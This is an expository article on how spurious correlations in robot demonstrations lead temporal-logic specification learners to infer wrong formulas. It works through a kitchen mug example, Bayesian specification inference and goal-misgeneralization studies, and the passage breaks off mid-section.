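# Spurious Correlations Among Propositions in Demonstrations of Temporal Tasks

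## What is a temporal task, and how is its formula learned from demonstrations?

A temporal task is one in which order and timing matter. For example, a robot might have to fetch a mug and then go to the sink, or reach a loading dock without ever entering a wet area. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating such requirements. An LTL formula can serve as a task's specification by defining which executions are correct. Few people can write these formulas reliably, so researchers have built algorithms that infer them from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task well.

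The inference can go wrong when features of the demonstrations always occur together. If every mug in the recordings is red, the learner cannot distinguish "holding a mug" from "holding a red object" from the recordings alone. If the demonstrator always passes the window first, the recordings fit a rule that the window must come first. A spurious correlation is a regularity like these that holds in the demonstrations but is not part of the task.

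### Propositions and traces

A proposition is a statement about the current state that is true or false at each time step. The running example is a kitchen robot with four propositions: *mug* (the robot is holding a mug), *red* (it is holding a red object), *window* (it is at the window) and *sink* (it is at the sink). When the robot holds a red mug, both *mug* and *red* are true.

The robot's data consist of joint angles and camera images, so it needs a labelling function, which maps each state to the set of propositions true in that state. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from temporal specifications, writes this function as L: S → 2^AP, where S is the set of states and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of the propositions. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it to a set of event detectors. Someone has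 to build these detectors separately from the logic, and *Do It for HER* (2026) notes that earlier work on logical rewards treats them as a black box.

A trace is the sequence of sets obtained by applying the labelling function to each state of a demonstration in order. The trace {window}, {}, {mug, red} describes a robot that starts at the window, then is in a state where none of the four propositions is true, then holds a red mug. The learner uses only traces, so it cannot distinguish between states with the same labels. If no proposition describes the mug's weight, the weight cannot appear in any formula.

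### The four operators

LTL began as a language for specifying concurrent programs, and its standard semantics uses infinite traces. Demonstrations end, so work on learning from them often uses the finite-trace version set out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013). A formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and a trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first step. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the language has temporal operators, which let a formula's truth at one step depend on other steps.

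| Formula | True at a step when | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X mug ("next") | there is a next step and *mug* is true there | {window}, {mug} | {mug}, {window} |
| F sink ("eventually") | *sink* is true now or at some later step | {window}, {}, {sink} | {window}, {mug} |
| G(not window) ("always") | *window* is false now and at every later step | {}, {mug}, {sink} | {mug}, {window}, {sink} |
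| (not sink) U mug ("until") | *mug* is true now or at some later step, and *sink* is false at every step before that | {window}, {}, {mug}, {sink} | {window}, {sink}, {mug} |

The until formula (not sink) U mug forbids the robot from visiting the sink before it has held a mug, and also requires it to hold a mug at some point. A robot that stands still for the whole trace therefore violates it. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of common requirements, also uses a "weak until", which drops the second requirement and allows the left-hand side to hold to the end. With the strong version, a mistaken rule such as (not mug) U window keeps the robot from holding a mug until it has visited the window, and also makes that visit compulsory.

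### The kitchen task

The true task is F(mug and F sink), which means that the robot holds a mug at some step and is at the sink at that step or later. Here are two demonstrations.

Demonstration 1: {}, {window}, {}, {mug, red}, {mug, red}, {mug, red, sink}

Demonstration 2: {window}, {mug, red}, {mug, red, sink}, {sink}

Both traces satisfy the formula. In the second, the robot has put the mug down by the last step. *Mug* and *red* have the same truth value at all ten steps, so they are co-extensive propositions, and in both traces the robot is at the window before it first holds the mug. Perhaps the household owns only red mugs, and the window lies between the charging dock and the cupboard. The task requires neither a red mug nor a visit to the window. A robot that carries a blue mug straight to the sink produces the trace {mug}, {mug, sink} and completes the task.

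The formula also permits more than the English sentence might suggest. For example, it accepts {mug}, {}, {sink}, where the robot abandons the mug on the way. A designer who wanted to rule that out would write F(mug and sink) or something stronger.

### The learning problem

In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) start by requiring an LTL formula that every trace in a given finite set satisfies. In practice, the learner searches a limited class of formulas, such as all those up to a certain size, and returns one of them.

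Finding a formula that fits the demonstrations is easy because many do. Gupta and colleagues give the example trace {p}, {p}, {p}, which satisfies G p, F p, and the formula that lists p at the first, second and third steps. In their survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) call learning from successful traces alone ill-posed, because the smallest formula that fits any such set is the constant "true", which every trace satisfies. At the other extreme, a formula can accept the demonstrated traces and reject everything else. A learner therefore needs a further preference to choose between formulas that fit equally well.

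The oldest preference is for small formulas. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, use an off-the-shelf logic solver to check whether any formula of size n fits the data, and increase n until one does. This gives sensible results when the data include negative examples, which are traces of the task done wrong, because they rule out the formula "true". Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, give the example of an office robot that collects waste and empties it into a container. They begin with one good trace (office, then container) and one bad trace (container, then office), which F(office and F X container) separates. Then they add two bad traces in which the robot visits the places in the right order but crosses a wet area. The old formula accepts these traces, so the learner has to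 add G(not wet) to reject them.

Robot demonstrations seldom include such failures. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, point out that it can be unsafe to ask a demonstrator to spill the drink or crash into obstacles. They instead assume that the demonstrator pursues a goal at roughly minimal cost, and they prefer formulas under which the observed behaviour makes sense. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, make no assumption about the demonstrator. They cap the size of the formula and look for one that fits the demonstrations as tightly as possible, meaning that no other formula within the cap fits them while accepting only a proper subset of the same traces. Without the cap, this search would end in a formula that accepts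 only the demonstrations.

None of these ways of choosing guarantees the right choice. Roy and colleagues cite a 1967 result by Gold that, for classes that include LTL formulas on finite traces, positive examples alone do not allow exact identification, even as the number of examples grows without limit.

Measurement error is a separate problem. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for faulty sensors by letting the learner fit any trace that differs from the recorded one in at most k truth values. The kitchen traces contain correlations even though every label is correct. The paper also describes a robustness test in which Neider and Gavran added an irrelevant proposition to their traces and still recovered the correct formulas. That proposition could vary independently of the task. *Red* is a harder case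 because it always has the same truth value as *mug*.

### The three-part template

Another way to tame the search is to fix the form of the formula in advance. In 2018 Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, proposed a template for robot tasks such as setting a dinner table. A specification in this template joins three lists with "and":

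- G(p) for each constraint p that must hold throughout, such as keeping clear of obstacles;
- F(p) for each subtask p that the robot must complete at some point;
- (not b) U a for each pair of subtasks in which a must come before b.

The full version attaches conditions to the subtasks and orders so that, for instance, the robot need not visit a place it cannot reach. The kitchen example has no such conditions. The orders cannot form a cycle, and they are transitive, so if a precedes b and b precedes c, the list also contains "a before c". Shah and colleagues assume that the designer supplies the propositions, the labelling function and the candidates for each list. Learning then means choosing which candidates to include. Their method, Bayesian specification inference, chooses them using a prior over formulas and a likelihood for the demonstrations.

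The kitchen task does not quite fit the template. The nearest template formula, F mug and F sink and (not sink) U mug, is stricter than the true formula, F(mug and F sink). For example, the trace {sink}, {mug}, {sink}, in which the robot starts at the sink, fetches the mug and returns, satisfies the true formula but violates the template one. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), a catalogue of mission requirements, distinguishes a "sequenced visit", which allows an early arrival at the later location, from an "ordered visit", which does not. A learner limited to the template would therefore be slightly too strict here, even with ideal demonstrations.

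It could also be wrong in many ways. Suppose all four kitchen propositions are candidates for all three lists, and any non-circular set of orders is allowed. There are then 16 × 16 × 219 = 56,064 ways to fill in the template. The two demonstrations eliminate most of them. No proposition holds throughout either trace, so the G list must stay empty. All four hold at some point, so any of the 16 possible F lists fits, and 55 of the 219 sets of orders agree with both traces. That leaves 880 candidates that fit perfectly, some of which express the same requirement. Only 8 mention neither *red* nor *window*, and one of those is the empty specification, which requires nothing.

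### Why learn a formula at all?

A designer can write the formula by hand or learn it from examples, the two main routes listed in the review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). Neider and Roy describe writing formulas by hand as tedious and error-prone, and regard the shortage of usable specifications as a major bottleneck in formal verification. The typical user in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) has a delivery robot and knows exactly how it should behave, but cannot express that in temporal logic. Numerical reward functions are an alternative to formulas, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) observes that for goals like patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles, they are hard for people to interpret and may not match the true objective.

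Other software can use the learned formula as a reward, a planning goal or a monitor. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) describes the standard way to build a reward, which is to convert the formula into a finite automaton (a small machine that reads the trace one step at a time) and give a reward of 1 in the automaton's accepting states and 0 elsewhere. A reinforcement learner is then trained to satisfy the formula. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a planner builds the behaviour directly from the specification, and the behaviour is claimed to be correct relative to that specification, its grounding (the link between its symbols and the world) and the modelled actions. For monitoring, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, inferred specifications for large air-combat exercises and used them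 to judge whether a mission had met its objectives. On an example mission, the verdicts aligned well with those of an expert acting as commander.

In each of these uses, a mistake in the formula causes mistakes in practice. Suppose the kitchen learner returns F(red and F sink) and (not mug) U window, which both demonstrations satisfy. Used as a reward, this formula gives full reward for taking a red apple past the window to the sink. A planner that follows it sends the robot past the window on every trip, and finds no valid plan when a chair blocks the way there. A monitor rejects the blue mug that went straight to the sink. The planner may even come with a sound proof of correctness, but the proof only shows that its plans satisfy the learned formula, which describes the wrong task.

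## How does a correlation put the wrong proposition into the formula?

A formula learner checks a candidate formula against the demonstrations by testing whether each trace satisfies it. In the two kitchen demonstrations, *mug* and *red* always have the same truth value, so replacing any occurrence of *mug* with *red* in any formula doesn't change which of these traces satisfy it.

### The substitution argument

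Let p and q be co-extensive in a set of demonstrations. For any formula φ, let φ′ be φ with one or more occurrences of p replaced by q. The claim is that φ and φ′ have the same truth value at every step of every demonstration.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. It starts with single propositions, then takes each operator, assuming the claim holds for the smaller formulas the operator joins.

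- **Single propositions.** If φ is p and φ′ is q, the claim is just the definition of co-extension. Any other proposition stays as it was.
- **"Not", "and", "or".** The truth of the whole at a step depends only on the truth of its parts at that step, and the swap leaves those truth values alone.
- **X ψ.** This depends on whether there is a next step and on whether ψ is true there. The swap affects neither.
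- **ψ U χ.** This depends on the truth of ψ and χ at the current step and later ones, where the swap again changes nothing. The same reasoning covers F and G.

These cases cover every formula. In particular, φ and φ′ agree at the first step, so they get the same verdict on every demonstration.

The proof needs p and q to agree at every step. *Window* and *mug* both become true in each kitchen demonstration, but at different steps. Replacing *mug* with *window* in F(mug and F sink) gives a formula that both demonstrations still satisfy. The same replacement in F(mug and sink) gives a formula that both violate, because the robot is never at the window and the sink at once. Swapping propositions is guaranteed to produce a tie for every formula if they are co-extensive, meaning they agree at every step, but looser correlations produce ties only for some formulas.

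Logicians call a context extensional if replacing a term in it with another that applies to exactly the same things never changes whether the whole statement is true. Statements about what people want are not extensional. In a house where the mugs are exactly the red objects, "she wants a mug" can be true while "she wants a red object" is false. A demonstrator can therefore intend one of two such propositions and not the other, even though the verdicts on the demonstrations would be the same either way.

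If m propositions are all co-extensive with one another and a formula mentions them k times in total, each mention can be any of the m, so m^k formulas fit the data equally well. The kitchen formula F(mug and F sink) has one mention of one of two co-extensive propositions, so there are two candidates. With three co-extensive propositions and four mentions, there are 81, and a learner choosing among them at random would have a 1 in 81 chance of returning the intended one. This counts formulas as written, and some of them may be logically equivalent.

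Whether all m^k formulas also have the same size depends on how the learner measures size. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* counts the nodes of the formula's syntax tree, so a swap relabels a node and leaves the size unchanged. Neider and Gavran count distinct subformulas, so repeated mentions of *mug* count once. The template formula F mug and F sink and (not sink) U mug has eight distinct subformulas. Replacing one mention of *mug* with *red* raises the count to nine, and replacing both returns it to eight. Under that measure, a preference for small formulas eliminates the versions that mix *mug* and *red* but leaves all-*mug* and all-*red* tied.

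### Why more data of the same kind does not help

If all the mugs in a household are red and nothing else there is, *mug* and *red* would have the same truth value at every step of every recording, even across ten thousand recordings. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a related case in software, where two processes take turns using a shared resource. From one trace, an existing learner may return a formula stating only that the first process starts at its first instruction. The formula is correct but useless, and more traces may not change it, because every possible trace starts that way.

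Holding back some demonstrations for testing does not help either. If they come from the same kitchen, F(red and F sink) gets a perfect score on them, as the true formula does.

Similar failures occur when the correlation is imperfect. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained numerical reward functions on about 52,000 comparisons between pairs of simulated robot trajectories. The learned rewards ranked the better trajectory higher in 93 to 98% of held-out comparisons. But robots trained to maximise those rewards succeeded only 10% of the time at reaching a target, 60% at feeding a patient and 1% at scratching an itch. Robots trained on the true reward succeeded 83%, 99% and 97% of the time.

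In the feeding task, most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth therefore tracked the distance between them, and the learned reward relied on that difference. The robot could raise its score by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. This example involves a learned reward rather than a formula, and the training data contained some evidence against the misleading features, but high held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem.

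Fresh random tests can be just as uninformative, because random behaviour in an environment seldom breaks the regularities that the environment imposes. Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* reports how often random tests exposed wrong formulas from a version of the learner that sometimes stopped too early. When the test traces set every proposition at random, 60 tests caught all 44 wrong formulas. When the traces came from random actions in simulated environments, 60 tests caught 3 of 135, and 300 tests caught 21. The mistakes did not all come from co-extensive propositions, but the comparison shows how much the detection rate depends on the source of the test traces.

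Failed examples that preserve the correlation don't break the tie either. Suppose someone records the robot putting a red mug down and never reaching the sink, which gives the trace {mug, red}, {}, {}, and labels it a failure. This eliminates both F mug and F red, because they accept the trace. F(mug and F sink) and F(red and F sink) both correctly reject it, so both remain candidates.

A trace can separate the two formulas only if *mug* and *red* differ at some step, but not every such trace does. In {mug, red}, {mug, red, sink}, {red}, the robot delivers a red mug and then picks up a red bowl. The propositions differ at the last step, but both formulas accept the trace. A delivery of a blue mug separates the formulas because only one of them accepts it.

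Without such a trace, the choice depends on something other than the verdicts. Neider and Gavran's learner returns whichever of the smallest consistent formulas the logic solver finds first. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* lists formulas by size and breaks ties by a fixed textual order. If that order were alphabetical, *mug* would come before *red*, but renaming *red* to *crimson* would reverse them. The order matters less in that system because its learner can query a teacher about a trace that satisfies only one of the two formulas, which a learner working only from recordings cannot do.

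For a Bayesian learner whose likelihood depends only on the verdicts, the posterior odds between the two formulas equal the prior odds. Learners that also consider how much behaviour a formula permits or how costly the demonstrator's actions were can rank the two formulas differently, but that ranking depends on those extra assumptions.

A user can also constrain the formula's syntax directly. Zhang and colleagues built a tool, ATLAS, that accepts such constraints alongside the traces, such as a requirement to mention a particular region. A constraint forbidding *red* would resolve the kitchen tie, but the user would already have to suspect that colour was a problem.

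### Substitutions and additions

Correlations produce two kinds of error. In a substitution, the wrong proposition replaces the right one, so the formula describes a different goal. For example, `F(red and F sink)` wrongly accepts a red bowl and wrongly rejects a blue mug. In an addition, the formula keeps the right goal but adds an unwanted condition. For example, `F(mug and F sink) and (not mug) U window` accepts only traces that complete the true task, but it rejects some of those traces.

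The table shows how different correlations can change the kitchen formula. It uses three more propositions: *lamp* (the kitchen light is on), *open* (the cupboard door is opening) and *beep* (the door is beeping). The arrow means "if ... then".

| Correlation in the demonstrations | A formula it can produce | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Co-extension: *mug* and *red* always agree | F(red and F sink) | Substitution |
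| One-way implication: every mug is red, but some red objects are not mugs | F(red and F sink) | Substitution |
| The same one-way implication | F(mug and red and F sink) | Addition |
| Constant proposition: the light is always on | F(mug and F sink) and G lamp | Addition |
| Constant order: the window always comes before the mug | F(mug and F sink) and (not mug) U window | Addition |
| By-product: a beep always follows the opening of the door | F(mug and F sink) and G(open → X beep) | Addition |

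Suppose the demonstrator sometimes moves a red bowl aside before fetching the mug, as in {red}, {}, {window}, {mug, red}, {mug, red, sink}. *Mug* and *red* are no longer true at exactly the same steps, but *red* is still true whenever *mug* is. Replacing *mug* with *red* in F(mug and F sink) therefore keeps the formula true on every successful demonstration, because making one part of an "and", an "or" or any of the four temporal operators true at more steps can never turn the whole from true to false. Under a "not" the effect reverses, so the same replacement can make a true formula false. This trace satisfies (not mug) U window but violates (not red) U window, because the robot holds the red bowl before it reaches the window.

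Failed examples are also more useful here than under co-extension. If someone records the robot taking the red bowl to the sink and labels the trace wrong, F(red and F sink) no longer fits the data, even though every mug is still red. F(mug and red and F sink), which adds red to mug, still fits, and only an example with a blue mug can rule it out.

**Constant propositions.** If a proposition is true at every step of every demonstration, the data can't distinguish it from the constant "true". For example, if the lamp is always on, a learner can add "and lamp" to any part of a formula, or add G lamp ("the lamp is always on") as a separate rule, without changing how any demonstration is classified. The robot will then not fetch a mug in the dark.

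Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case with a mobile robot and three regions, A, B and a dangerous region R. In the good trace, the robot starts in A, then moves to B and stays there. In the bad trace, it starts in B, enters R and never leaves. The developer wants a rule against getting stuck in R. A learner may instead return "A and X G B", which requires the robot to start in A and be in B from the next step on. This formula separates the two traces, but it requires behavior that was incidental to the one good trace.

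**Constant order.** The window rule, (not mug) U window, is an extra ordering constraint, which is a learned rule that puts one event before another when the task does not require that order. By the substitution argument, (not red) U window also fits those two demonstrations.

**By-products.** If the cupboard beeps one step after its door opens, every trace satisfies G(open → X beep). In a kitchen with a silent cupboard, that rule forbids opening the door, so the robot cannot get the mug. A by-product can also replace the correct proposition. If the task were simply to open the cupboard, F beep would fit the demonstrations as well as F open, and a robot might satisfy it by setting off a kitchen timer that beeps. The best-known by-product in imitation learning is a car's brake light, which comes on when the driver brakes.

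In another example, from Zhang and colleagues, two processes share a resource. Each process repeatedly does other work, raises a flag, waits for the other process, uses the resource and lowers its flag. In the bad trace, both processes wait forever. The analyst wants the rule that a waiting process eventually gets the resource, but an existing template-based learner may return the rule that a waiting process eventually goes back to its other work. Both rules reject the bad trace, and in normal operation a process always goes back to its other work after using the resource.

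The learner's preference among formulas affects which error is more likely. A preference for small formulas discourages additions, because an extra condition makes the formula larger. For example, F(mug and F sink) has size five, and F(mug and red and F sink) has size seven. The same preference does not discourage substitution, because replacing *mug* with *red* leaves the size unchanged.

Roy and colleagues' preference for the tightest formula within a size limit has the opposite effect. Once the limit reaches seven, the learner can consider F(mug and red and F sink), which fits the demonstrations. This formula accepts a proper subset of the traces that either shorter formula accepts, so neither F(mug and F sink) nor F(red and F sink) can be the tightest. The learner avoids simply substituting one proposition for the other, but it can no longer return the true formula.

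The two errors can be hard to tell apart from the way a formula is written. In F mug and F sink and (not sink) U mug, changing only the first *mug* to *red* gives an addition, because the last part still requires a mug before the sink and the changed part also requires a red object at some point. Changing only the last *mug* to *red* gives a different goal, in which a red object must come before the sink and a mug can come at any time.

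### The blue-mug test

To see how these errors affect a robot, suppose a kitchen contains one blue mug and one red bowl, both in the cupboard. The robot's gripper starts empty and can hold one object at a time. The table shows whether the true formula and three learned ones accept each of three possible trips. All four accept both original demonstrations.

| Trip | F(mug and F sink), the true task | F(red and F sink) | F(mug and F sink) and (not mug) U window | F(mug and red and F sink) |
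|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue mug straight to the sink: {}, {mug}, {mug, sink} | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Red bowl straight to the sink: {}, {red}, {red, sink} | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Blue mug by way of the window: {}, {window}, {mug}, {mug, sink} | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

A planner can track progress on F(red and F sink) with a three-stage automaton. In stage 0, the robot has not yet held a red object. In stage 1, it has held one but still has to reach the sink. In stage 2, it has completed the task. The automaton for the true formula is identical except that it leaves stage 0 when *mug* becomes true.

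On the second demonstration ({window}, {mug, red}, {mug, red, sink}, {sink}), both automata stay in stage 0 at the window, enter stage 1 when the robot picks up the red mug, and reach stage 2 at the sink.

In the new kitchen, the true and learned automata are in different stages as soon as the robot picks something up. If it takes the blue mug, the true automaton enters stage 1, but the learned one stays in stage 0 even after the robot carries the mug to the sink. If the robot takes the red bowl, the learned automaton enters stage 1 and then reaches stage 2 at the sink. The planner's search works correctly, but the learned condition for leaving stage 0 is wrong, so the planner sends the robot for the bowl and records a success.

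How the robot fails depends on what else is in the room. With a red mug next to the red bowl, the planner could choose either, so the robot might behave correctly on some days and not others. With only a blue mug, there would be no valid plan, and the failure would appear to come from an overly strict rule.

Picking up the blue mug before visiting the window permanently violates the extra rule (not mug) U window, so the robot delivers the right object only after a detour to the window. A robot that holds one object at a time has no valid plan for F(mug and red and F sink), but one with two grippers could satisfy it by holding the blue mug and the red bowl together.

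An addition thus tends to appear as a detour or a refusal, while a substitution can lead the system to produce the wrong result and report success. Additions are not always the milder error, because detours can be dangerous and refusing a task can cause harm.

The choice between *mug* and *red* matters because blue mugs are possible. By contrast, the taxi in the Taxi environment of *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* cannot deliver without a pickup, so "deliver" and "pick up, then deliver" are either both true or both false on every feasible trace.

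*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a test similar to the blue-mug test. An agent was trained by reinforcement learning to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then placed in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out trials in which it had to cross the red line to get there. During training, the yellow object and the line had been the same object.

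That result does not cleanly separate the effect of colour from that of visibility. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the images for the agent made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this difference and trained more than 1,000 agents across their experiments. In a first set of 100 agents, differing only in random seed, most still strongly favoured the yellow gem over a red line. When the test line was green, many chose the line.

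Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this behaviour to the way images encode colour. A yellow object appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can detect it through either one. They trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, where the yellow line looked the same in both channels. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers favoured each, and many had no strong preference. The two channels had been interchangeable during training, and the random seed influenced which one an agent relied on, much as search order can decide between *mug* and *red*.

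These agents learned policies (rules for choosing actions) rather than formulas, so the experiments do not measure how often a formula learner makes a substitution. They do show that this kind of error is easier to detect in a formula than in a policy. Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed many trained agents and specially coloured test objects to find out which signal mattered, whereas a reader can see the wrong proposition in F(red and F sink).

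## Why is a waypoint that is always visited first learned as a rule?

A preference for small formulas makes the window rule less likely to be learned. Bayesian specification inference, the method that Shah and colleagues built around the three-part template, has the opposite effect. Every clause that the demonstrations satisfy raises a formula's score, and each new demonstration raises it further, so an unintended regularity can add as much to the score as a real requirement.

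### How the method scores a formula

The method starts with a prior, which gives each way of filling in the template a probability before any data arrive. The prior includes each candidate constraint and each candidate subtask in the formula with probability 0.8.

The orders come from a randomly drawn task graph, in which an arrow from a to b means that a must come before b. Shah and colleagues describe three ways of drawing it:

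- Prior 1 shuffles all the subtasks into a single chain, so every pair has a fixed order.
- Prior 2 shuffles them and then cuts the sequence into separate chains, with a 0.3 chance of a cut after each subtask. Subtasks in different chains can come in any order.
- Prior 3 builds a forest of trees by adding subtasks one at a time. Each new subtask either starts its own tree or goes somewhere below the root of an existing one, and larger trees attract more of them. A subtask must come before everything below it, but its siblings are free.

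Since implied orders count too, a chain of four subtasks contributes six order clauses.

The likelihood measures how probable a demonstration would be if the formula were the true specification. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the environment and the demonstrator. Because they don't know those details, they use a substitute computed from the formula alone, called the complexity-based likelihood. A formula with N clauses allows 2^N combinations of true and false clauses, and only one makes the whole formula true. If all the combinations are equally likely beforehand, a demonstrator who wasn't following the formula would satisfy it by chance with probability 1/2^N. The method therefore gives a demonstration that satisfies the formula a weight of 2^N, so adding a clause that every demonstration satisfies doubles the weight of each one.

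The underlying idea is the size principle, which Shah and colleagues take from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. Among hypotheses that fit the data, the more restrictive one becomes relatively more likely with each example. Suppose a hidden die has either six sides or twenty, and five rolls all come out at six or below. Either die could have produced those rolls, but each result had a 1 in 6 chance with the small die and a 1 in 20 chance with the large one. The five results together are therefore about 411 times as likely with the small die.

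Shah and colleagues compare this with a complexity-independent likelihood, which gives a demonstration the weight 1 − ε if it satisfies the formula and a small ε if it does not. The weight is no higher when the satisfied formula is stricter.

### How a coincidence becomes evidence

In the kitchen, the template formula closest to the true task has three clauses: F mug, F sink and (not sink) U mug. Adding the window rule (not mug) U window requires a second new clause, because the window must then also come before the sink. Both demonstrations satisfy both new clauses, so each demonstration multiplies the odds of the longer formula by four. Two demonstrations multiply the odds by 16, and ten similar ones would multiply them by more than a million.

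The prior does little to prevent this. If the four kitchen propositions are the candidate subtasks, prior 2 gives odds of only 9 to 7 in favour of the version without the window orders, and the first demonstration outweighs that. The prior wrongly favours the clause F window, which requires a visit to the window at some point, even before any demonstration. An inclusion probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the clause, which rise to 16 to 1 after two demonstrations and 4,096 to 1 after ten.

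The same arithmetic applies to F red. This learner tends to require both *mug* and *red*, whereas a learner that prefers small formulas might replace *mug* with *red*.

The window lies between the charging dock and the cupboard, so even a demonstrator who doesn't care about the window passes it first every time. The correct factor for each demonstration is therefore one, not two. Doubling would be fair if such a demonstrator passed the window first about half the time, because passing it first ten times in a row would then be surprising and a rule would be a reasonable explanation. A likelihood that models how the demonstrator moves and what they try to minimize can account for the room's layout, but this one doesn't include it.

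Clauses also overlap, which inflates the credit further. A fixed order of five subtasks has ten order clauses, which multiply the credit by 1,024 per demonstration, although five subtasks have only 120 possible orders. Similarly, (not mug) U window already requires a visit to the window, yet adding F window to the formula doubles the credit again.

Failed examples do little to correct the bias. The longer 2021 paper by Shah and colleagues extends the method to learn from them by giving a formula less credit when it accepts a trace labelled as a failure. But a formula that adds an extra ordering clause to the true clauses rejects every trace that the true formula rejects. When both formulas reject a failure, the method gives the longer one only very slightly less credit. If the longer formula has 13 clauses and the true one has 12, each such failure multiplies the odds in favour of the longer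 formula by about 0.9999, whereas each success that satisfies both doubles them.

### Ordered, partly ordered and unordered waypoints

Shah and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents that visited waypoints on a flat map while avoiding five threats, which moved between demonstrations. If a threat covered a waypoint, the agent did not have to visit it.

In the first scenario, the agent had to visit four waypoints in a fixed order. With prior 1, the complexity-based likelihood was better at recovering the complete specification, while the complexity-independent likelihood gave more probability to simple, uninformative formulas. Part of the reason is that each of the five threat clauses and four visit clauses is included with probability 0.8, so the chance that all nine are present is 0.8^9, or about 13%. The complexity-independent likelihood does not raise that chance as satisfying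 demonstrations accumulate. The bias towards restrictive formulas is therefore useful, because without it the learner leaves out real requirements.

The other two scenarios tested whether the learner could leave waypoints unordered.

| Scenario | True orders | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Four waypoints | 1, 2, 3, 4 in sequence | Prior 2 recovered the exact specification with more examples; prior 3 had not recovered all the orders with 30 |
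| Five waypoints | 1, 3, 5 in sequence; 2 and 4 free | With 10 or more demonstrations, both priors had the true formula among their five most probable |
| Five waypoints | None | With 10 or more demonstrations, both priors ranked the true formula first |

Ten demonstrations is a plausible threshold if the agents chose freely among the permitted orders. A given pair of free waypoints would then have only a 1 in 512 chance of appearing in the same order all ten times. In the second scenario, though, the threshold is less strict than it sounds, because the true formula can be among the top five while a formula with an extra order ranks first.

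Prior 3 did better than prior 2 when the waypoints were ordered and examples were few, but it produced more extra orders when the waypoints were free. Shah and colleagues attribute both effects to a bias towards long chains. One would expect this trade-off, because a prior that favours orders helps the learner find real ones from fewer examples but also makes it find more that aren't there.

However, the published settings do not produce that bias. For five waypoints, the average number of orders before any data is 5.2 under prior 2 and only 1.3 under prior 3. Under prior 3, starting a new tree has weight 5, while the existing trees have a combined weight of at most 4. The tendency in the experiments may therefore come from the code or the sampling procedure rather than the prior as the paper describes it.

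### Fork before spoon

The real-world test was setting a dinner table. Six participants gave 71 demonstrations across four table layouts, using up to eight pieces: a large plate, a smaller plate, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true specification required the wrists to stay clear of a centrepiece, every piece in the layout to end up in its place, and the large plate, smaller plate and bowl to be set down in that order.

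With prior 2, the true formula was among the five most probable in every case. With prior 3, the learner added ordering constraints. Even after all 71 demonstrations, its most probable formula required the fork to be placed before the spoon. Shah and colleagues found from the recordings that only four demonstrations broke this condition.

Nobody had told the participants to place the fork first, but the learner treated this common habit as a rule. The size principle explains how it could do so despite four clear counterexamples. Each of the other 67 demonstrations doubled the weight of the formula with the extra clause. The calculation also treats the demonstrations as independent, although each participant gave several. A participant who always picks up the fork first therefore doubles that weight again with every demonstration.

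Some of the 67 demonstrations may not have tested the order at all. Each order clause has the form "if the first subtask is required, then the second must wait for it". When a layout has no fork, the condition is false, so the clause counts as true. When a layout has a fork but no spoon, placing the fork is enough to satisfy the clause. Only a table with both pieces can show whether the participant put the fork first, but every demonstration that satisfies the clause contributes the same doubling.

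The false fork rule barely lowers the score on the study's main measure, which divides the number of clauses that the learned and true formulas share by the number that appear in either. The true formula has 12 clauses (one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the orders). The learned one has those 12 plus the fork rule, so their similarity is 12/13, or 92%. The paper's claim of more than 90% similarity can therefore be true even if the most probable formula contains a false rule.

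### How much should a violation count?

Whether four counterexamples should have been enough depends on the penalty for a demonstration that violates a formula. The rule that Shah and colleagues print for this penalty is hard to reconcile with the one they describe in words.

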